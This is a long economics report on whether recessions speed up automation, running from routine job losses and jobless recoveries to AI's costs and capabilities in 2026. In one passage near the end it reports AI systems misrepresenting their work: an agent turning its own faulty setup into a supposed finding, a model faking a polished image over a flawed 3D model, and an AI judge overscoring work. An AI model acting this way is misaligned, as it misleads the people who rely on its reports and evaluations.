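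But expansions last much longer than recessions. A drop of 0.19 points a quarter adds up to more than 7 percent over a ten-year expansion, while a drop of 0.54 points a quarter adds up to about 2 percent over a year-long recession. This calculation is rough because, in the model, some of a recession's effect carries over into the recovery. Still, it suggests that the lack of new routine jobs in expansions contributed at least as much to the long decline as the heavier losses in recessions. Non-routine job growth in expansions also halved, so part of the slowdown was not specific to routine work.

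Gaggl and Kaufmann also found a smaller effect on jobless recoveries than Jaimovich and Siu did. They simulated employment with the routine cluster's old growth rates but kept the shocks to individual occupations. Simulated employment recovered significantly faster than actual employment, but took at least eight quarters to regain its trough level, and 13 quarters after the 2007–2009 recession. In Jaimovich and Siu's counterfactual, the same recoveries took 10 to 18 months. When Gaggl and Kaufmann restored the old growth rates for both clusters, the recoveries took 5, 6 and 10 quarters. By this estimate, changes in routine work account for part of the jobless recoveries but leave much unexplained.

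### Canada

Jaimovich and Siu's test outside the United States used total employment because comparable figures by occupation were scarce. *Automation and Reallocation* (Blit, 2020) applied a similar method to Canadian data by occupation. Between January 1987 and December 2019, the share of Canadians aged 15 and over in routine jobs fell by 5.4 percentage points, from 28.2 to 22.9 percent after rounding. The share fell by 6.5 points during three downturns that made up 20 percent of that period. This was 121 percent of the total decline, because routine employment rose slightly between the downturns.

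This looks like an even stronger version of the American result, but the two are hard to compare because Blit dates recessions by the growth cycle. That cycle tracks output relative to its trend, so a period of slow growth can count as a recession. The dates include no recession in 2001 but do include a mild downturn from late 2014 to mid-2016, which Blit notes is not always considered an official recession. Canada lost 359,000 routine jobs in that downturn, more than the 330,000 it lost in the one that ended in 2009. If the mild downturn does not count as a recession, a large share of the losses happened outside recessions.

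Blit's data also start too late to show whether Canadian routine jobs came back after earlier recessions. They did not come back in the three years after each of the downturns that ended in 1992, 2009 and 2016. Blit concludes that recessions are crucial periods for automation but, like Jaimovich and Siu, did not measure automation directly.

Statistics Canada describes a more gradual but consistent shift toward managerial, professional and technical jobs over roughly the same period. The share of employed men in these jobs rose from 23.5 percent in 1987 to 29.6 percent in 2019. Both descriptions can be true because Statistics Canada measured shares of employment, and the routine share falls during an expansion whenever non-routine jobs grow faster, even if no routine job disappears.

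## Whether technology explains the pattern: cities, countries and the pandemic

Counts of routine workers cannot show whether employers were installing technology, but comparing cities can provide better evidence. If recessions push firms to automate, employers in the hardest-hit cities should install more new equipment and change the jobs they offer more than employers elsewhere. These differences should remain after unemployment in those cities has fallen.

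### Job advertisements in hard-hit cities

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, made this comparison for the Great Recession. They studied nearly 100 million online job ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 American metropolitan areas. The data company Burning Glass Technologies had gathered the ads from about 40,000 job boards and company websites.

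Ranking cities by the jobs they actually lost would have been misleading, because a city can lose jobs for local reasons that have nothing to do with the recession. Hershbein and Kahn instead predicted each city's loss from the mix of industries it had before the recession:

shock = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × change in the industry's national job growth between 2006 and 2009)

Suppose car making employs 20 percent of workers in one city and 5 percent in another, and job growth in car making drops by 15 percentage points nationally. Car making alone would make the predicted shock 2.25 points worse in the first city. The actual gap in predicted shocks between a hard-hit area (worse than 90 percent of the others) and a lightly hit one (worse than only 10 percent) was 2.6 points. Unemployment rose about two percentage points more in the hard-hit area between 2007 and 2009,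 but the difference disappeared within a few years of the recession's end.

The recession hit Detroit hard and Pittsburgh lightly. In 2007, about a third of job ads in each city listed an education requirement. By 2010 the share had risen in both, but by nearly 10 percentage points more in Detroit, where requirements were still high in 2015.

Across all areas, the share of ads with an education requirement rose 5.4 percentage points more by 2010 in a hard-hit area than in a lightly hit one, and the share asking for experience rose 5.0 points more. About three-quarters of the extra rise for education and 85 percent of the extra rise for experience remained in 2015. The national share of ads with an education requirement rose from 34 percent in 2007 to an average of 57 percent in 2010–2015, but Hershbein and Kahn leave this rise out of their estimates because it could reflect changes in how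 firms used online advertising.

Economists call it upskilling when employers ask for more education, experience or skills for the same occupation. Comparing ads within occupations gives much the same result, so the rise did not come from hard-hit cities advertising more jobs in high-skill occupations. The table shows the extra increase since 2007 in hard-hit areas, in percentage points.

| Requirement | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
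|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 5.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Experience | 4.9 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Cognitive skills | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Computer skills | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Employers may have become pickier because many skilled people were looking for work. Sasser Modestino, Shoag and Ballance reached this conclusion from a version of the same data, arguing that firms lowered their requirements again as the labor market improved. Hershbein and Kahn reply that this argument relies heavily on a dip in requirements in 2012, after which they rose again. Their own results also hold when they adjust for local unemployment and for employment among people with different levels of education. The firms that raised their requirements most by 2010 had kept an average of 60 to 70 percent of the increase in 2015.

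This makes it unlikely that opportunism explains all of the upskilling, but hard-hit areas had not fully recovered by 2015. Relative to 2007, the employment rate of people with no more than a high school education was still about one percentage point lower there than in lightly hit areas. Employers there may therefore still have had unusually many applicants to choose from. Hershbein and Kahn instead see the gap as a possible sign that new technology had made some workers' skills obsolete.

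### Computers and other equipment

Hershbein and Kahn measured technology directly, using a survey by the market research firm Harte-Hanks that counts personal computers at business sites. Between 2000 and 2006, the number of computers per worker changed similarly in hard-hit and lightly hit areas. A gap had opened by 2008, and by 2012 sites in hard-hit areas had added about 1.5 more computers per pre-recession employee than sites in lightly hit areas. If the recession had only revealed earlier automation, computer purchases should not have surged in hard-hit areas after it began.

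A gap this large is hard to believe for a typical workplace. Hershbein and Kahn say a few areas with extremely high numbers partly explain it. When they dropped the extremes, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant from 2008 to 2012. By 2014 the estimate had fallen to about one computer per worker and was no longer statistically significant. Lightly hit areas may have been starting to catch up, in which case the recession mainly brought investment forward.

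Firms that bought equipment also tended to raise their requirements. In hard-hit areas, requirements rose 30 to 50 percent more at firms that had added many computers than at firms that had added few. Hershbein and Kahn found a similar difference when they compared publicly traded firms by their total holdings of property and equipment. But a firm can add computers without automating anyone's work. The technological change they study also includes moving routine work overseas, which could leave more demanding jobs at home too.

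Nearly half of the upskilling came from changes within firms, and nearly half came from new advertisers with higher requirements replacing firms that advertised in 2007 but not later. Some of the firms that stopped advertising may have closed, as Caballero and Hammour's model of outdated producers would predict, but others may just have stopped hiring.

These results are compatible with the finding by Anzoategui and colleagues that firms adopt technology more slowly in downturns. A comparison between cities cannot show whether the recession sped up investment in the country as a whole. The recession could have slowed adoption everywhere, but least in the hardest-hit places.

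### What happened to clerical and sales jobs

Hershbein and Kahn also looked separately at routine manual jobs and routine cognitive ones, such as clerical and sales work. They scored occupations on how routine their physical and mental tasks were and counted the top quarter on each scale as routine. The table shows how these jobs changed in hard-hit areas relative to lightly hit ones.

| Measure | Routine manual jobs | Routine cognitive jobs |
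|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing a job, 2009 | Rose 1.5 points more than in other jobs | Rose slightly more than in other jobs |
| Share of local employment | Fell by about 2 points, half of it regained by 2015 | Rose slightly |
| Education requirements | Extra rise in 2010, gone within a few years | Extra rise of 0.5 points in 2010 and about 1 point in 2013–2015 |
| Median hourly wage | Almost no change | Grew 0.5 percent more than in other jobs by 2015 |

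Workers in routine manual jobs were nearly three times as likely as other workers to lose their jobs because of the shock. The clerical and sales jobs mostly survived but became more demanding. Hershbein and Kahn suggest that software made people in these jobs more productive if they had the skills to use it. For example, data analysis software can help a salesperson choose customers better, but someone still has to make the sale. By contrast, a camera system that checks parts on an assembly line can replace the inspector.

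This is the most important evidence on office work from the Great Recession, and it suggests that technology augmented workers more than it replaced them. But it does not show that clerical jobs were safe, because comparing cities would not reveal losses if software had eliminated these jobs at the same rate everywhere. Nationally, clerical and sales employment fell sharply during that recession, and Jaimovich and Siu found that office jobs, like factory jobs, disappeared mainly in recessions.

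The two teams also define "routine cognitive" jobs somewhat differently. Hershbein and Kahn report that their measure of these jobs has a correlation of only 0.21 with Jaimovich and Siu's broad occupational groups, compared with 0.66 for routine manual jobs. (A correlation of 1 would be an exact match.) Some of the office jobs that Jaimovich and Siu count as lost may therefore not be among those that Hershbein and Kahn found to be upskilled.

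An employer can also keep a job but fill it with someone more qualified. If a clerk leaves and the employer hires a graduate who can use a database, the number of clerks stays the same, but people with the first clerk's education have one fewer job to apply for. Job ads describe what employers want from new staff but don't show what happened to existing staff, and they overrepresent growing firms and skilled occupations.

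### Industries that swing with the economy

In *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, Foote and Ryan offer a rival explanation to automation. They attribute part of the job losses among middle-skill workers in recessions to volatile industries such as manufacturing and construction. Their employment figures go back to 1947.

Foote and Ryan found that employment in routine manual jobs had been highly sensitive to the business cycle since the late 1940s, and that this sensitivity had been stable. If automation had made these jobs easier to cut in recessions, the sensitivity should have risen as machines improved. Given the actual path of GDP, factory output and home building, a model using data from before 1986 predicts routine manual employment in the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–2009 about as well as one using later data.

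Construction is a useful comparison because builders are hard to replace with either machines or foreign workers. Until the Great Recession, middle-skill construction jobs grew in step with the industry's other jobs. Yet middle-skill construction workers, like factory workers, became unemployed in large numbers in every recession. An occupation's long-term decline therefore cannot be the only reason its workers lose their jobs in a recession.

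Clerical and sales jobs are harder to explain this way. They did become more sensitive to the business cycle, but they had reached roughly their current sensitivity by the early 1970s, before their share of employment began to fall. High-skill jobs also became more sensitive, even though technology was favoring them. Both facts count against automation as the cause. But in the Great Recession, clerical and sales employment fell much further than Foote and Ryan could explain with the changes in GDP, factory output and home building, even with a model based on recent decades. Automation is one possible reason for the rest of the decline.

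Jaimovich and Siu's industry checks answer part of the argument about industries, since most of the routine jobs lost since 1990 were outside manufacturing and construction. But the checks do not address another explanation for the weak recoveries. Foote and Ryan argue that employment grew slowly after recent recessions because output did too, and that "slow" describes these recoveries better than "jobless". Jaimovich and Siu found that output took about as long to regain half its loss as it had after earlier recessions. These claims can both be true because the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 were mild, so output could regain half of a small loss without growing fast enough to create many jobs. To blame technology for all the missing jobs, one would have to show that employment was weak relative to output growth.

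Foote and Ryan accept that automation and trade have reduced middle-skill employment over the long run. Their evidence on what happens to workers after they lose these jobs suggests that the damage can last. Among unemployed people from middle-skill jobs outside manufacturing and construction who found new work between 1994 and 2013, fewer than 10 percent moved into high-skill jobs. Many other unemployed middle-skill workers stopped looking for work, though some may have started again within a month or two.

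### Recoveries in other rich countries

If technology caused the American jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, because the same computers and industrial robots were on sale in Europe and Japan. Graetz and Michaels (2016) tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, using data on 28 industries and 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011.

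Growth in hours worked over the two years after a recession was slightly weaker after 1985 than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. GDP also recovered more slowly after 1985, so growth in hours was not especially weak relative to output growth.

Next they asked whether recoveries had become worse in the industries most exposed to technology. They measured exposure in three ways: how routine an industry's tasks were, how much of its capital consisted of information and communication technology in 1995, and what share of its work robots could do. Industries with many routine tasks had deeper recessions than others, but this was already true before 1985, and the difference did not grow afterwards. The same was true of industries whose work robots could do, though there the difference may have shrunk slightly. In industries with a lot of information technology, there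 was some evidence that hours grew more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries, but not in the second.

The United States was the exception. Recent recoveries there were weaker in industries with many routine tasks, as Jaimovich and Siu's explanation predicts. Graetz and Michaels conclude that technology may have contributed to the American pattern but did not cause jobless recoveries elsewhere.

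In their own test across 14 countries, by contrast, Jaimovich and Siu found weaker employment recoveries after 1990 than before. But the two tests measure different things.

| Feature | Jaimovich and Siu | Graetz and Michaels |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 14 | 17 |
| Measure of work | Total employment | Hours worked |
| Periods compared | Before and after 1990 | Before and after 1985 |
| Test of exposure to technology | None | Routine tasks, information technology and robots, by industry |

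Hours and employment can recover at different speeds. Suppose a firm with 100 employees cuts everyone's week from 40 hours to 36 in a recession and restores it afterward. Hours worked rise by 11 percent in the recovery, but employment does not rise. Where firms often cut hours instead of jobs, a recovery can look jobless even though hours worked are growing strongly.

Jaimovich and Siu's result is also weak evidence about the cause. Employment may have recovered more weakly simply because output did, as Graetz and Michaels's GDP figures suggest. Without separate figures for routine and non-routine jobs, weak total employment cannot show that technology was responsible. Graetz and Michaels test the cause more directly, so their evidence should count for more there.

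But their test could also miss real losses of routine jobs, because it measures exposure by industry, while Jaimovich and Siu classify people by occupation. A hospital that replaces its records clerks with software loses routine jobs even though health care is not a routine industry. Transportation is among the least routine industries on Graetz and Michaels's measure, but Jaimovich and Siu count transport workers as routine. Outside the United States, industries with many routine tasks did not have slower long-run employment growth after 1985. Yet other researchers have found that middle-wage occupations shrank across Europe, so much of the change there probably happened within industries.

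Graetz and Michaels partly addressed this by separating workers by education. After 1985, recessions seemed to become worse for workers with a middle level of education, but recoveries did not. But education is only a rough guide to whether a job is routine, and their annual data blur the timing. For example, under their rule, 2008 is the only year of the Great Recession that counts as a recession in the United States, so the heavy job losses of early 2009 count as part of the recovery and make it look worse than it was.

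If the United States is different, it may be because its employers can dismiss people more easily. Graetz and Michaels also mention Berger's argument about the decline of unions and research suggesting that longer unemployment benefits slowed American hiring. Under any of these explanations, similar technology could lead to sudden job losses in one country and gradual ones in another. Blit's results for Canada suggest that the pattern may not be uniquely American, but they depend on treating mild slowdowns as recessions.

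### The pandemic as a test

The recession of early 2020 looked like a chance to watch automation speed up. The economists David Autor and Elisabeth Reynolds warned of "forced automation", in which firms facing lockdowns and sick or absent workers would turn to machines and keep them afterward. *"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?* (Ding and Saenz Molina, 2020) gives examples from that year. The Pennsylvania Turnpike laid off 500 toll collectors after switching to cashless tolls, hotels installed check-in kiosks, and meatpacking plants turned to robots to keep workers from infecting one another.

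Ding and Saenz Molina expected the pandemic to encourage automation in three ways. Firms that had already laid people off might buy machines instead of rehiring, because machines cannot catch a virus. Firms with growing sales but too few healthy workers might automate to meet demand. Mass layoffs would also make reorganizing less disruptive, as in the earlier argument about restructuring costs.

Ding and Saenz Molina tested this with the household survey that Jaimovich and Siu had used. They sorted occupations using estimates by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. In the early 2010s, Frey and Osborne had asked technology experts which jobs machines could fully take over, then used the answers to make estimates for other occupations. Ding and Saenz Molina called an occupation automatable if its estimated chance of automation was at least 70 percent. These occupations, which included cashiers,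 receptionists and office clerks, accounted for about 61 million jobs in January 2020.

By April, employment had fallen 21.9 percent in automatable occupations and 10.6 percent in the others. By August, the gap had shrunk from 11.3 percentage points to 4.2, equivalent to about 2.6 million jobs. Ding and Saenz Molina took the remaining gap as tentative evidence that the pandemic had accelerated automation.

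Lockdowns were also more likely to stop automatable jobs, because about 77 percent of them could not be done from home, compared with 50 percent of other jobs. Ding and Saenz Molina therefore compared jobs with similar exposure to the pandemic. Among jobs that could not be done from home, the gap between automatable and other occupations was still 5.7 points in August. Among remote-capable jobs, automatable occupations had done slightly better than the others, by 0.6 points. If firms had been using the crisis to replace office staff with software, the gap should have appeared in remote-capable jobs too.

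A gap of 5.7 points among jobs with similar exposure is harder to dismiss, but the comparison is rough. Waiters and plumbers both have to work in person, but lockdowns closed restaurants while people still needed plumbers. The gap was also much smaller when Ding and Saenz Molina compared routine jobs with non-routine ones, because the pandemic destroyed many service jobs that earlier recessions had largely spared.

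Ding and Saenz Molina also looked at the Great Recession to judge whether the losses would last. Employment in automatable occupations fell 9.7 percent between 2007 and 2010, compared with 0.4 percent in other occupations. By 2018 it was only 1 percent above its 2007 level, while employment in other occupations was 11 percent above. They call the losses largely permanent. By their figures, however, both groups grew by between 11 and 12 percent from 2010 to 2018. Automatable occupations as a group regained the jobs they had lost, but their employment remained lower relative to other occupations than it had been in 2007.

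### Evidence from later in the pandemic

European data covering a longer period do not support the idea that automation sped up. *COVID-19 and automation* (Lábaj and Vitáloš, 2024) tracked job losses up to August 2022. In the second and third years of the pandemic, workers in automatable occupations were more likely than others to lose their jobs. But this had also been true before the pandemic, and the effect disappeared once the study accounted for it. Automation may well have continued at its earlier pace, but the pandemic does not seem to have increased the risk to these workers.

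The same problem could affect the American estimates. Comparing each month with January 2020 shows how much further automatable jobs fell than other jobs, but not how much of that gap would appear in any recession.

Bonilla Mejia and colleagues explain that lockdowns and fear of infection reduced the supply of workers in Colombia, which could have made labor more expensive relative to machines. In *Is the Covid-19 pandemic fast-tracking automation in developing countries?*, they compared job openings and salaried employment across occupations before and after the pandemic began. Both fell more in occupations that were easier to automate, especially among women, people over 40 and workers in low-paid occupations, but they found no evidence of a lasting effect. Colombia has low productivity and many informal workers, so its firms may have had less reason to replace workers than firms in richer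 countries.

Ding and Saenz Molina's US figures end four months after the trough. That is too early to tell whether routine jobs came back, since Jaimovich and Siu judged earlier recoveries over two years or more. Total employment rebounded much faster than after 2009. Almost 60 percent of the jobs lost by April 2020 had returned by August, and total payrolls passed their pre-pandemic level in 2022. This was clearly not a jobless recovery, but total employment could have recovered even if routine jobs did not. Settling the question would require extending Jaimovich and Siu's count of routine workers, which ends in 2017, and comparing it with the pre-pandemic trend.

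Even a clear answer would apply only partly to an ordinary recession. In 2020, firms closed because of government orders and the risk of infection, and many expected to reopen with the same staff. A restaurant that had to shut for two months had little reason to redesign its kitchen if it expected its customers back. Firms that did feel pressure to automate often felt it because they were short of workers, whereas in most recessions workers are plentiful.

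Governments also gave firms unusual help to keep their staff. The United States offered small businesses loans that they did not have to repay if they kept paying their workers, and many European governments paid part of the wages of people on reduced hours. This support probably prevented many permanent layoffs that might have led firms to reorganize. It also left some firms with more cash to invest, so its net effect on automation is unclear.

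The technology was different too. In 2020, a hotel could install a check-in kiosk but not buy a general-purpose AI system that could draft contracts, write software and answer complicated emails. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after Lábaj and Vitáloš's data end.

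## How AI changes the cost of replacing workers

The distributor's $900,000 outlay and three months of disruption resemble what firms have usually faced when they automated. A company bought equipment or software, adapted it to its own procedures and trained people to use it before saving anything on wages. AI changes most of these costs but doesn't always lower them.

| Term in the firm's decision | Earlier automation | AI in late 2026 |
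|---|---|---|
| Outlay | Firm buys equipment or software in advance | Firm mostly pays by use |
| Disruption | Work slows or stops during the changeover | Staff can keep working while the firm tries AI on the same tasks |
| Speed of installation | Months or years | Days for simple uses, much longer where AI must fit into company systems |
| Checking output | Faults tend to repeat, so the firm can fix them once | Errors vary, so someone may have to check each piece of work |
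| Range of jobs | Mainly routine tasks, usually one kind per machine | Routine and non-routine cognitive work, but little physical work |

The contrast is only partial, since firms were renting office software by the month long before ChatGPT. That software mostly helped clerks do their work, though, while AI can do some of the work without them.

### Paying by the task

AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens that the Fable model reads and $40 per million that it writes. If handling an order meant reading 20,000 tokens and writing 2,000, it would cost 24 cents, and 100,000 orders a year would cost $24,000.

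Harder work costs far more, because the model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of difficult tests. At that price, 100,000 orders would cost $2.65 million. O'Shei advises using such models only when cheaper ones fail. An order desk would rarely need them. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), a review by a widely read AI commentator, finds Fable not appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

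AI prices are also falling. Fable 5.2 is cheaper than the version before it, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model beats Fable 5.2 at 5 percent of the cost. Falling prices give a firm a reason to delay buying a machine. A firm that pays for AI by use has less reason to wait, because it can switch to a cheaper model later, although it will have to test the new one.

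Installation can be quicker too if AI can use the software a firm already has. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as able to fill out online forms and update customer records by using what is on the screen, as an employee would. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this kind of work, it scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for the previous model. A distributor might therefore keep its existing order system, but it could not yet leave the AI to run that system alone.

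### The distributor with cheap AI

Suppose that AI cuts the distributor's outlay to $100,000 and the disruption to one month, while the saving remains $300,000 a year.

| Situation | Annual profit | Interest rate | Value of the saving | Restructuring cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | $2 million | 10% | $1.14 million | $267,000 | Act |
| Slump | $400,000 | 10% | $1.14 million | $133,000 | Act |
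| Slump with costly credit | $400,000 | 16% | $0.98 million | $133,000 | Act |

The distributor now automates in all three situations. At 10 percent interest, it would decide against automating only if it earned more than about $12.4 million a year, because a month of disruption would then cost more than the project was worth.

The distributor also has less reason to wait for a slump it sees coming. The original example assumed that it would get five years of savings whenever it automated, as it would from a machine that wears out in that time. A subscription has no fixed life, so a year's delay loses a year's savings. By waiting, the distributor would avoid $133,000 in lost profit but give up $300,000 in savings.

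If AI is this cheap to adopt, the main argument for expecting firms to install it during recessions is much weaker. But installing AI and dismissing staff are separate decisions. The $300,000 is the pay of eight clerks at $50,000 each, or $400,000, minus $100,000 to run the software. The distributor gains that money only if it stops paying the clerks or gives them other work worth their pay.

In a good year, the distributor may have plenty of other work for the clerks, such as calling customers, chasing late payments or helping open a new branch. Keeping them avoids severance pay and retains people who could take their old work back if the software performed poorly. When sales fall, much of that other work is no longer worth $50,000 a year per clerk. The software is already running, so the distributor can dismiss all eight clerks at once with no further disruption. Cheap AI could therefore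 make job losses in a recession more sudden, even if firms adopt it gradually.

The number of people at risk depends partly on how long the expansion lasts. Clerks leave for other jobs, especially when jobs are easy to find. If 15 percent leave each year and the distributor replaces none of them, about half remain after four years. So a recession soon after widespread adoption would lead to more dismissals than one in 2029 or later, the most common forecast among economists polled by the Financial Times and the Booth School.

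### From freelance projects to whole jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work that earlier automation mostly did not affect, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Most of its 240 projects are past work by freelancers, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

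The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 16.1 percent in July 2026. That November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the increase. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, says that a second AI agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending faulty work back for correction. The limit on computing costs per project was $150 for Claude Fable 5, the top scorer, and $50 for the other models. At $150, the AI would cost three-quarters of what the freelancer charged for the median project. But a firm could use the same methods, so the higher scores still reflect what it could buy.

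The index covers only some kinds of freelance work, so a score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI could do 41.3 percent of all freelance work, let alone of all jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking with a client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each project also comes with complete instructions, so the index does not test whether AI can find out what needs doing, which is much of a manager's or lawyer's job.

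Tests on employees' own tasks give more reason for caution. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on the regular work of the research organization Epoch AI, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best models met 65 percent of Epoch's standards for its staff, and every piece of their work would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models did not meet the employee standard either.

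Yet a firm can cut jobs without automating any of them completely. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because AI usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it. If AI can do enough tasks like this, fewer people can do the remaining work. The economist Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did. This is one former manager's judgment, and it drew many objections. Furman also separates what AI could reproduce from whether it should replace the staff. But the council's work is clearly non-routine and cognitive, and cutting its staff to ten would remove about 70 percent of the jobs without automating any of them from start to finish.

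People do not necessarily have less work when AI can do a project. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

The range of AI's abilities is also a reason to doubt that displaced workers would find new work as they have in the past. Mazeika and colleagues point out that people who lost their jobs to the electronic calculator could learn work that a calculator could not do. An AI able to do all current remote work could probably also do many of the new jobs that displaced workers moved into. Such an AI does not exist yet, since current systems still fail most projects on the index.

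### The costs that remain

Someone has to find AI's mistakes, and the Remote Labor Index can be used to estimate roughly how long this takes. Suppose a firm gives AI 100 projects that would each take an employee 11.5 hours, or 1,150 hours in all. It then checks the results and has an employee redo the failures from scratch. Evaluators for the index took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, so having three people check each of the 100 projects would take about 57 hours of work in total.

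| Share of projects AI completes | Hours of work saved | Hours of checking | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | 29 | 57 | −28 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | 475 | 57 | 418 |

On these assumptions, it took 13 months for AI to go from wasting staff time to saving more than a third of it. The estimate leaves out the price of the AI. It also favors AI because the evaluators could compare its work with the freelancer's finished version, which a firm would not have. If checking took two hours per project, the net saving would be 275 hours, and at 4.75 hours it would disappear. But the estimate may also understate the saving, because employees can often repair a flawed draft faster than they could start again.

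Firms cannot yet hand the checking to another AI with much confidence. The Decoder reports that in the July tests, an AI judge gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. GPT-5.5 had also faked an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

Mistakes that get past the checks create liability. If the distributor's software quotes a wrong price or promises an impossible delivery date, the distributor will usually have to cover the loss or risk losing the customer. At 100,000 orders a year, one $500 mistake in every thousand orders would cost $50,000 a year.

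Checking and liability are running costs, so they reduce the yearly saving in both booms and slumps. In the cheap version, the distributor would decide against AI in a good year if these costs took more than about $230,000 of the $300,000 saving. In a slump, the threshold would be about $265,000. A recession would change the decision only if the costs were between those two figures.

Integration and reorganization are different because the firm pays for them upfront. The AI may need access to stock records, customer contracts and the billing system, with limits on what it can change. Managers also have to decide who approves unusual orders and who answers for errors, and then redesign the remaining jobs. If this added $600,000 to the distributor's upfront costs and extended the disruption to three months again, the restructuring would cost $1.2 million in a good year and $800,000 in a slump.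 The saving is worth $1.14 million, so the distributor would again wait for the slump, when it would go ahead even at 16 percent interest.

Whether firms wait for a recession to install AI depends more on how much they must reorganize their work to use it than on the price of the models. Using AI to draft letters requires little reorganization, so firms can start whenever they like. Running a claims department with AI and a quarter of the staff requires a lot, so managers may well postpone it until business is slow.

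### What Gopinath and Tasci expect

In her May 2024 speech, published by the IMF, Gopinath argued that profitable firms can afford to invest in automation and still keep less useful workers. The extent of automation becomes visible only in a downturn, when firms lay those workers off. She estimated that AI put 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies at risk, including high-skill ones, and concluded that the next downturn could bring "unprecedented job losses". She described this as a significant risk, not a prediction.

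She repeated the argument that November. *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption* (Confino, 2024) summarized it as saying that widespread replacement will not happen until a recession strikes, but it quoted her as saying only that the lack of visible losses "doesn't mean you won't see an abrupt shift in a recession". By March 2026, she saw a risk of job losses "much bigger" than those after the 2008 financial crisis if a recession came in the next few years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* (2026).

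Murat Tasci, a senior US economist at JPMorgan, argued in August 2025 that AI "might induce large scale displacement" in non-routine cognitive jobs during the next recession, according to Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge*. He reasons that where automation is expensive to adopt, a recession lowers the cost of restructuring.

But on J.P. Morgan's page about the forecast, Tasci also argues that high-wage occupations may come under pressure because AI is making adaptation cheaper. The two arguments are in tension because the cheaper adaptation becomes, the less a firm gains by saving it for a recession, as the distributor's new figures show. Tasci's account works best if adaptation is now cheap enough to be worth doing for professional jobs but still disruptive enough for firms to postpone. Gopinath's account does not have this problem, since the firms in it install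 AI in good times and wait for a recession only to dismiss people.

Their forecasts combine measured facts with comparisons to the past.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI can do parts of non-routine cognitive jobs | Direct tests, on selected projects and tasks |
| Firms keep staff they no longer need while business is good | Evidence of labor hoarding in past business cycles, but not specific to AI |
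| Firms cut replaceable jobs around recessions | Counts of routine jobs since 1990, though automation may not be the main cause |
| Non-routine cognitive jobs will follow the same pattern | Analogy with routine jobs |
| Those jobs will not come back | Analogy with routine jobs |

The last two steps are the weakest, because high-skill employment either held up in past recessions or recovered soon afterward. Recent evidence from Tasci shows that people from non-routine cognitive jobs, once the smallest group among the unemployed, now outnumber people from non-routine manual jobs. Their risk of unemployment may have risen, but this could also be just because more people now work in such jobs.

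Gopinath's 30 percent needs similar caution because it describes how many jobs AI could take over, not how many firms would cut in one recession. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) covers a newer estimate from Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs that AI will displace up to 9 percent of workers, or about 15 million Americans, over a decade. If a recession brought a third of those losses forward, about five million people would lose their jobs on top of those a recession would put out of work anyway.

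Briggs also expects the losses to cluster in a downturn, and offers some new evidence. Across 25 occupations that past technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Most occupations lose jobs when unemployment rises, so this alone does not show that technology was responsible. He also estimates that productivity gains from technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when unemployment was already rising. This supports the argument more directly, but the effect is small compared with the rise in unemployment of several percentage points in a severe recession.

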